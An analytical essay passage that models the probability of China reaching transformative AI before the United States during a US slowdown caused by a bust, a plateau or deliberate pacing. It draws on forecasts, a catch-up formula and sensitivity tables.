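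Major new ideas are harder to predict. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that kind of reasoning have gained six points a year. A lab that missed reasoning would have advanced at about 43% of the frontier pace. OpenAI had the idea first, and Chinese labs could see that it worked. Without a leader, they would have to find the next major idea themselves or wait for someone else to find it.

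Chinese labs have plenty of good researchers but less experience leading. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. AI Under Heaven compares China's imitation to that of the Soviet Union, which copied American chips so closely that it never got ahead.

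In this scenario, the pace of the best Chinese lab matters more than the average. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, and that labs inside big technology companies need it much less. It supports this by noting that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba. ByteDance is a better example because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Another says he thought distillation could help ByteDance catch up but would hardly let it overtake. ByteDance also has one of China's largest stocks of Nvidia chips. If its models keep up with the frontier under the ban, that will be some of the best evidence that a Chinese lab can advance quickly without distillation.

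A reasonable range for the strongest Chinese lab's pace is 0.4 to 0.8, with a middle value of about 0.6. This is a judgement that depends heavily on IFP's conversion of compute into months. The August report's figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth four and a half months. At that rate, one doubling a year from better methods would give a pace of about 0.7 instead of 0.5.

### Two ways of slowing down

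ChinaTalk uses the evidence on drafting to examine two policies and concludes that the US lead would survive either one better than most people assume.

The first policy limits what US labs may use, such as their compute or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk expects US labs to lose a good part of their lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. IFP's conversion implies that a lab that gave up half its chips would fall back by just over three months, and one that gave up three-quarters would fall back by six and a half months. Chinese labs would still be short of chips, and the US progress they follow would be slower.

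This argument is strongest for a one-time cut to American compute. If a limit instead froze American compute while Chinese compute kept growing, the US would lose more of its advantage every year. ChinaTalk chose its two cases to be politically realistic as well as effective, so its conclusion applies more to moderate limits than to the long slowdown this scenario requires.

The second policy lets US labs keep developing models but makes them wait longer before release, by an extra six months in ChinaTalk's example. Chinese labs would fall six months further behind the models inside US labs if they depended completely on the latest American releases, and no further behind if they did not depend on them at all. American development would continue at full speed, so ChinaTalk expects the true lead to hold and perhaps to grow. Measurements based on release dates could make the lead seem to shrink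 at first, because a Chinese model might be released only a month after an American one of equal ability.

Release delays would also cost US companies sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese labs. The delays would not count as a US slowdown here because they don't slow development.

Neither case fully addresses Amodei's worry that a slowdown longer than the US lead would let China pass. He treats the speed of Chinese labs as independent of what American labs do. If Chinese labs benefit from following American ones as much as IFP and ChinaTalk believe, they would slow down too, and the United States could slow down for longer than its lead before China passed it.

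### How long the slowdown would have to last

A formula shows how much the answer depends on the unassisted pace. It is an illustration, and readers can replace any of the values. It measures distance in months of progress at the normal US pace:

- D is how far the United States is from TAI when the slowdown starts.
- L is the US lead.
- c is the unassisted pace of Chinese labs.
- s is the US pace during the slowdown, as a share of normal.
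- W is the length of the slowdown in months.

Chinese labs have to cover D + L, so they arrive after (D + L)/c months. The United States covers sW during the slowdown and the rest at normal speed, so it arrives after D + (1 − s)W months. China is first only if

W > [(D + L)/c − D] / (1 − s).

The formula assumes that sW is less than D. Otherwise, the United States reaches TAI before the slowdown ends.

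The forward-looking gap, as scaling01 calls it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier. It equals the measured lead divided by c, so a lab that is nine months behind and moves at half the normal pace (c = 0.5) needs 18 months.

Suppose the US lead is nine months and US labs keep a quarter of their normal pace during the slowdown. The table shows how many months the slowdown must exceed for China to be first.

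| US distance to TAI at the normal pace | c = 1 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 19 | 40 |
| 36 months | 12 | 27 | 72 |
| 60 months | 12 | 35 | 104 |

If Chinese labs would advance just as fast without a US leader (c = 1), China reaches TAI first whenever the slowdown sets the United States back by more than its nine-month lead, no matter how far away TAI is. This is Amodei's rule, so his worry is justified in that case.

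At any lower pace, Chinese labs lose time on every month of the remaining distance to TAI, while the US lead adds to the delay only once. With TAI 36 months away and c at 0.5, lengthening the lead from seven months to nine adds about five months to the slowdown that China needs. Lowering c from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 20 months. The required slowdown of 72 months is about as long as each of the two past AI winters.

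If US labs ran at half speed for two years, the minimum that counts as a slowdown here, China would reach TAI first only if c, the pace of Chinese labs, were above 0.94. If US labs stayed at half speed permanently, they would reach TAI after 72 months, while Chinese labs would need 90 months if c were 0.5. Even a permanent slowdown to half speed would therefore let China arrive first only if c were above about 0.63.

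If c is 0.5 and US labs advance at a quarter of their normal pace, Chinese labs would catch up with them after three years and reach TAI four and a half years after that.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies the unassisted pace from the first day, but Chinese labs could keep learning from US work until they caught up. If they kept their normal pace until then, the slowdown would need to exceed 23 months instead of 27 when c is 0.8, and 56 instead of 72 when c is 0.5. This estimate is generous to China because it assumes that distillation works equally well all the way to the frontier.

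Chinese labs' unassisted pace would rise if Chinese factories produced many more chips and fall if the easy improvements ran out. The normal US pace isn't constant either. It has been faster since reasoning models arrived, so progress that takes 36 months at the new pace would take much longer at the old one.

Self-improving AI could matter more than either. If AI systems took over most AI research, labs might cover the last part of the distance to transformative AI very quickly. As of August 2026, Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence that this speedup had begun, since Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress after its Mythos models but Epoch's index did not. A Chinese lab that had passed a stalled United States might speed up first, although it would have fewer chips for running automated researchers and their experiments. American labs could also recover faster than the formula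 allows once their slowdown ended.

Stolen weights would be especially useful to Chinese labs if the United States slowed down because one of its labs had built a model that could automate research. Fist and colleagues expect foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority, because it could help train their own. A successful theft by China would eliminate the US lead and also raise the pace at which Chinese labs could advance without a US leader.

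The formula also leaves out what the United States could learn from China. Most Chinese labs publish their best models, and recovering American labs could build on them with far more compute. In the extreme case, American labs would catch up on the day the slowdown ended, and China would be first only if it reached TAI before then. With TAI 36 months away, the slowdown would then have to last 45 months instead of 12 when c is 1, 56 instead of 27 when c is 0.8, and 90 instead of 72 when c is 0.5. In practice, catching up would take months, so the required length would fall between the two figures in each case.

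A Chinese lab with a clear lead might stop publishing its weights, but Americans would still know its method worked. Gwern argues similarly in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that if the US built AGI first, its rivals would know it could be done and could borrow, steal or imitate it, so the US might keep its lead for only a year or two.

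## Putting a probability on the scenario

No published forecast appears to cover the whole scenario. Forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive, which company will build it and whether a Chinese model will top a leaderboard. Those forecasts leave out most of the steps in the scenario, so the estimate below is based mostly on judgement.

### Forecasts of who will lead

By November 2025, 61 people had answered *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answer options were companies instead of countries. Forecasters gave three American companies a combined 74% (Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%), which leaves 26% for everyone else, including xAI, Meta and every Chinese lab. If they are right, China's chance of building AGI first is below 26%, and that includes routes that don't involve a US slowdown.

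dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, put an easier question to Metaculus users. 136 forecasters gave it an 83% chance, and it resolved Yes on 28 May 2024. Chinese models were then about 14 months behind on Epoch's index, so a country could have a frontier lab and still trail by more than a year. Another question from the same day in 2023, Metaculus' *US : China ratio for the number of significant ML systems* (2023), counts each country's systems, which shows how much a country produces but not whether it leads.

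The closest match to a forecast of which country will reach TAI first is Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, a play-money market with about 24 traders. It resolves to the first country whose real economic output grows at an annualised rate of more than 30% for at least a quarter. In November 2025, traders gave the United States 38% and China 22%. The market could resolve to a country that didn't build the AI, and traders gave Singapore 6% even though it has no frontier lab. A second Manifold market is on whether China or the United States will announce AGI first, but according to its description, experts don't agree on what would count.

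The best-known prediction of a Chinese lead comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2025 edition predicted that "a Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) says this came true in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on the web development board of Arena (formerly LMArena), which ranks models by which answers people prefer. It adds that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

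The verdict is generous. *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, an essay State of AI Report published that same July, had set a stricter standard: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The prediction failed by that standard. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), published in October, described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The odds people gave beforehand also show how much the wording matters. According to the blog post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), Manifold traders gave the prediction 34%. The blogger gave it 40%, but would have bet heavily against any Chinese model truly being the world's best during 2026.

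State of AI Report (2026) publishes its full forecasting record, which its own authors grade. Of its 69 forecasts since 2018, 48% were correct, or 57% if partly correct ones get half credit. None of its nine forecasts for 2027 is about a Chinese lead, but one is relevant to the scenario because it predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model.

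Arena also makes the two countries look closer than Epoch's index does. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of about 40 points means people preferred Claude's answer roughly 56% of the time. Chinese models can be this close on Arena and still trail by seven months on hard tests, since most questions people ask don't need the best model.

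### Forecasts of when TAI will arrive

On 26 October 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median had been February 2033 in June, so it moved more than two years earlier in four months.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular AI panel expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the desk-based tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050,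 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

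Another question in the same survey, about the size of AI's impact by 2040, is closer to TAI. Its scale compares level 8 to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, so 35% for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. If the yearly chance is constant, 35% by 2040 means about 3% a year and a median around 2049. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

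The experts' forecasts may be too slow. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, shows how much forecast dates for AGI depend on definitions. It cites a survey whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wording of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The review does not address which country will build AGI. It also says the field has almost no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's accuracy, and it recommends asking conditional questions, such as how timelines would change if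 investment changed.

### Whether a slowdown would come before TAI

The scenario needs a US slowdown to begin before a US lab builds TAI. If TAI is near, there is little time for that to happen. Suppose that each year has the same chance *h* that a slowdown begins and the same chance *t* that the United States reaches TAI. The probability that the slowdown comes first is then

h / (h + t).

If *h* is 5% and *t* is 7%, for example, a slowdown comes first in 5 out of 12 cases, or 42%. Dividing 0.69 by the number of years until a median date gives *t*. Counting from the end of 2026, a median of mid-2030 gives about 20% a year, and a median of 2050 gives about 3%.

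| Median date for US TAI | h = 3% | h = 5% | h = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Late 2036 | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| 2050 | 50% | 63% | 73% |

The earlier estimate for the yearly chance of a qualifying slowdown was 3% to 9%, with a central value of 5%. The last column is for readers who think a slowdown is more likely than that. Moving the TAI date from mid-2030 to 2050 changes the result more than raising *h* from 3% to 8%.

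Neither chance is really constant. TAI is less likely in 2027 than the formula assumes if labs still have several hard problems to solve, and a bust is more likely while the debts of 2026 are coming due. The formula also assumes that the dates in the table are for a world without a slowdown. Some forecasters may already have allowed for one, in which case using their dates counts the slowdown twice.

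A later arrival of TAI raises the scenario's probability less than the table suggests, because China would also need a longer US slowdown. Suppose Chinese labs start nine months behind and advance at 0.8 of the normal US pace, while American labs slow to a quarter of their normal speed. The slowdown would have to last about two and a half years if TAI is three and a half years of normal progress away, and about nine years if it is 23 and a half years away. By the later date, though, China should be able to make many more of its own chips, which would raise its pace.

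### The estimate for each cause

All the values in the next table are judgements, although many build on evidence in earlier sections. Each cell gives a low, a central and a high value, and each condition assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Condition | Financial bust | Technical plateau | Deliberate pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A slowdown with this cause begins before US TAI | 4 / 14 / 25% | 4 / 14 / 25% | 4 / 14 / 25% |
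| 2. A strong Chinese lab stays funded and keeps aiming at more capable models | 45 / 65 / 80% | 15 / 30 / 45% | 70 / 85 / 95% |
| 3. Chinese labs keep up a high enough pace | 10 / 30 / 50% | 4 / 12 / 20% | 10 / 25 / 45% |
| 4. The slowdown lasts long enough for China to arrive first | 5 / 15 / 35% | 20 / 40 / 60% | 3 / 10 / 30% |
| All four | 0.01 / 0.4 / 3.5% | 0.005 / 0.2 / 1.4% | 0.01 / 0.3 / 3.2% |

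The central values add up to about 0.9%, the low values to 0.02%, and the high values to about 8%. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a reasonable range for the total is perhaps 0.2% to 3%. The estimate has no end date, so it includes cases where China builds TAI in the 2040s or later.

#### Condition 1: the slowdown begins in time

The central estimate of 14% is a third of 42%, because each cause has about the same yearly chance. It assumes a median TAI date of late 2036, between the Metaculus and expert forecasts but nearer to Metaculus because the experts have underestimated recent progress. The low estimate assumes a 1% yearly chance for each cause and TAI in mid-2030, while the high estimate assumes 3% and TAI in 2050.

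Readers may want to weight the causes differently. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that a long-running Stanford study concluded that scaling is hitting limits, which is a reason to raise the probability of a plateau. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is a reason to lower it, and seems to be the stronger evidence for the next year or two.

The chance of pacing depends mainly on how often something would frighten Washington into acting alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups of forecasters put the chance that AI causes a major disaster by 2050 above 50%, or about 3% a year or more at a constant rate. If half of these disasters led the United States to slow down without China, the yearly chance of pacing would be about 1.5%, close to the central value.

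A treaty that also slowed China would remove this route. In August 2025, 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. The chance of a treaty that slowed both countries is lower, because these figures include treaties that only monitor development, which might not slow either one.

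#### Condition 2: a Chinese lab keeps going

The central values come from the evidence on funding and ambition. After a bust, the low value is 45%, assuming that China's technology giants retreat to cheap products and DeepSeek's backers lose patience. The high value is 80%, assuming that private money stays available, as it did while Chinese AI shares were crashing in 2026, or that Beijing steps in.

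The low value of 15% applies if nearly all Chinese investors also lose faith after a plateau. The value rises to 45% if the Chinese state keeps funding alternatives to language models and one of its institutes becomes a serious contender.

Under deliberate pacing, it seems unlikely that every Chinese lab would pass up the chance to overtake the United States, so even the low value is 70%. The high value is 95%, which leaves a 5% chance that Beijing also decides to slow down without a treaty.

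#### Condition 3: the pace is high enough

For both a bust and pacing, "high enough" means at least 0.7 of the normal US pace. Slower labs could still win in an extremely long slowdown, so this cut-off makes the estimate slightly too low. The earlier range for the strongest Chinese lab was 0.4 to 0.8, with a middle value of 0.6, so the chance of 0.7 or more is well below a half.

If the United States has an AI bust, the chance that China reaches transformative AI first is 30%. Chinese labs would find it easier to hire laid-off researchers, and Washington might relax its chip controls to help Nvidia. The chance falls to 10% if distilling American models helps Chinese labs as much as the Institute for Progress estimates and the chip controls hold. It rises to 50% if DeepSeek's efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate without an American lab to follow.

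The central value for deliberate pacing is slightly lower, at 25%, because Washington would be less likely to relax its chip controls. The high value is 45%, for a case in which Chinese labs rely heavily on AI to automate research while American labs restrict it. The low value is 10%, for the same reasons as after a bust.

In a plateau, a Chinese lab would have to find a method that works where language models have failed. The earlier estimate for this was 12%, based on a 30% chance that somebody finds such a method within ten years and a 40% chance that the finder is Chinese. The low estimate of 4% uses 20% for both chances. The high estimate of 20% raises only the second chance, to 65%, as someone persuaded by Hannas and colleagues might.

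#### Condition 4: the slowdown lasts long enough

If TAI is three years of normal progress away, a Chinese lab working at 0.7 of the normal pace would reach it first only if American labs ran at a quarter of their normal pace for a little over three years. If TAI is ten years away, the slowdown would have to last about seven years. Both past AI winters lasted about six years, so a long bust is possible. But a deep one is unlikely, because the largest American companies can pay for frontier research from their own cash. Perhaps 30% of qualifying busts would last long enough, and half of those would be deep enough, which gives 15%. The low value, 5%, assumes that investors come back within about two years. The high value, 35%, assumes that losses on data-centre debt keep them away for most of a decade.

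In a plateau, the scenario requires China to build TAI before American labs copy its method. The central estimate for this remains 40%. The low estimate of 20% applies if American labs copy the method within months, as academics nearly did with AlphaFold 2, and then use their larger stock of chips. The high estimate of 60% applies if the method needs experience from millions of robots, which American labs could not gather quickly.

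Under deliberate pacing, officials in Washington would see Chinese models catching up and could lift the restrictions within weeks, with most American chips still in place. The central value is therefore only 10%, and the low value is 3%. The high value of 30% allows for the possibility of a disaster so bad that no American politician would want to lift the restrictions, even after China took the lead.

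### Which input matters most

The next table changes one condition at a time for all three causes and leaves the others at their central values.

| Condition changed | Total with low values | Total with high values |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The slowdown begins in time | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2. A Chinese lab keeps going | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 3. The pace is high enough | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4. The slowdown lasts long enough | 0.3% | 2.2% |

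The total probability depends most on the length of the slowdown and least on Chinese funding. This is a little surprising, because so much of the public debate is about whether China's AI industry could survive a crash. Even if a strong Chinese lab were certain to keep going, the total would be only about 1.7%.

The table understates the importance of the unassisted pace, because faster Chinese labs would also need a shorter US slowdown. Suppose Chinese labs would advance at the full US pace without a leader, as Amodei's argument assumes. In the smallest slowdown that counts, the United States loses 12 months of progress, which is more than its nine-month lead, so every slowdown caused by a bust or pacing would be long enough. Conditions 3 and 4 would then hold automatically for those two causes. The bust would contribute 9.1% and pacing 11.9%, and with the plateau unchanged the total would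 be about 21%.

A longer US lead would reduce this figure, even at the full pace. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, the smallest slowdown would no longer be enough for China to get there first.

At the other extreme, if no Chinese lab could manage more than half the normal pace, the bust and pacing routes would add almost nothing and the total would fall towards the plateau's 0.2%. Most of the disagreement about how likely the scenario is could therefore come from this one number, which nobody has measured. The 21% is also most of the 26% that Metaculus forecasters left for everyone outside the three leading American companies. Those forecasters evidently don't believe both that a slowdown is as likely as assumed here and that Chinese labs would keep their full pace.

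The estimate also counts only the first slowdown, but another could follow if the United States recovered without losing the race. At the central values, the expected number of slowdowns before TAI is *h*/*t*, or about 0.7, compared with a 42% chance of at least one. Counting them all would raise the estimate to about 1.6%, if each gave China the same chance.

### Common errors

#### Treating the conditions as independent

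The probabilities have to be multiplied separately for each cause of a slowdown, because a plateau has the best chance of meeting the fourth condition and the worst chance of meeting the second and third. Averaging each row of the estimate over the three causes gives 60% for the second condition, 22% for the third and 22% for the fourth. Multiplying these averages by the 42% chance of any slowdown gives 1.2%, about a third more than the correct 0.9%.

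The error can be larger within a single cause. Under the fourth condition, an American restriction imposed after a disaster must last while a Chinese lab is advancing quickly, and that advance would put pressure on Washington to lift it. Someone who overlooked this pressure might reasonably give the restriction a 30% chance of lasting for many years. Using 30% instead of 10% would triple the result for pacing, from 0.3% to 0.9%.

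The conditions can also become more likely together. If Washington let Nvidia sell freely to China after a bust, Chinese labs would have more reason to continue and would progress faster. When two conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that both hold is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together.

#### Reading "China leads if the US stops" as "China will lead"

If American labs stopped for good and Chinese labs continued, China would almost certainly take the lead eventually. How much this scenario raises China's overall chance of leading depends on how likely American labs are to stop, and they may well not. If the chance of a permanent stop is 2%, the scenario adds only two percentage points, even if China were certain to lead after a stop. China could also overtake stalled American labs without reaching transformative AI.

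Statements about what China "could" do are easy to misread in the same way. According to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI at Tencent, thinks a Chinese firm could lead all others in three to five years. He gave no probability, and he named chip production, including access to lithography machines, as a main obstacle. His remark is evidence that an informed person considers a Chinese lead possible, though his employer would like to be the firm that takes it.

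Some studies start from a premise without claiming it is likely. CNAS (2026), for example, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists in order to examine the effects on US–China competition, so its report is not a forecast of AGI.

#### Counting a short pause as a winter

Pauses like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 or Anthropic's six-week training delay don't count as slowdowns here, because the other values in the chain assume a slowdown that sets the United States back by at least a year. If such pauses counted, the yearly chance of deliberate pacing would be close to 100%, and a slowdown would almost certainly come before TAI. Putting that into the chain without changing the other values would wrongly raise the result for pacing from 0.3% to about 2%.

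Indirect signs, such as the size of the largest training run, can mislead too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though the group stressed that it was very unsure. If the guess is right, the largest runs stopped growing for a while as models kept improving, probably because labs put their extra compute into reinforcement learning and experiments. A plateau in the size of the largest run is therefore a weaker warning than it seems, but it becomes a serious one if labs' total spending on compute and their models' capability scores flatten as well.
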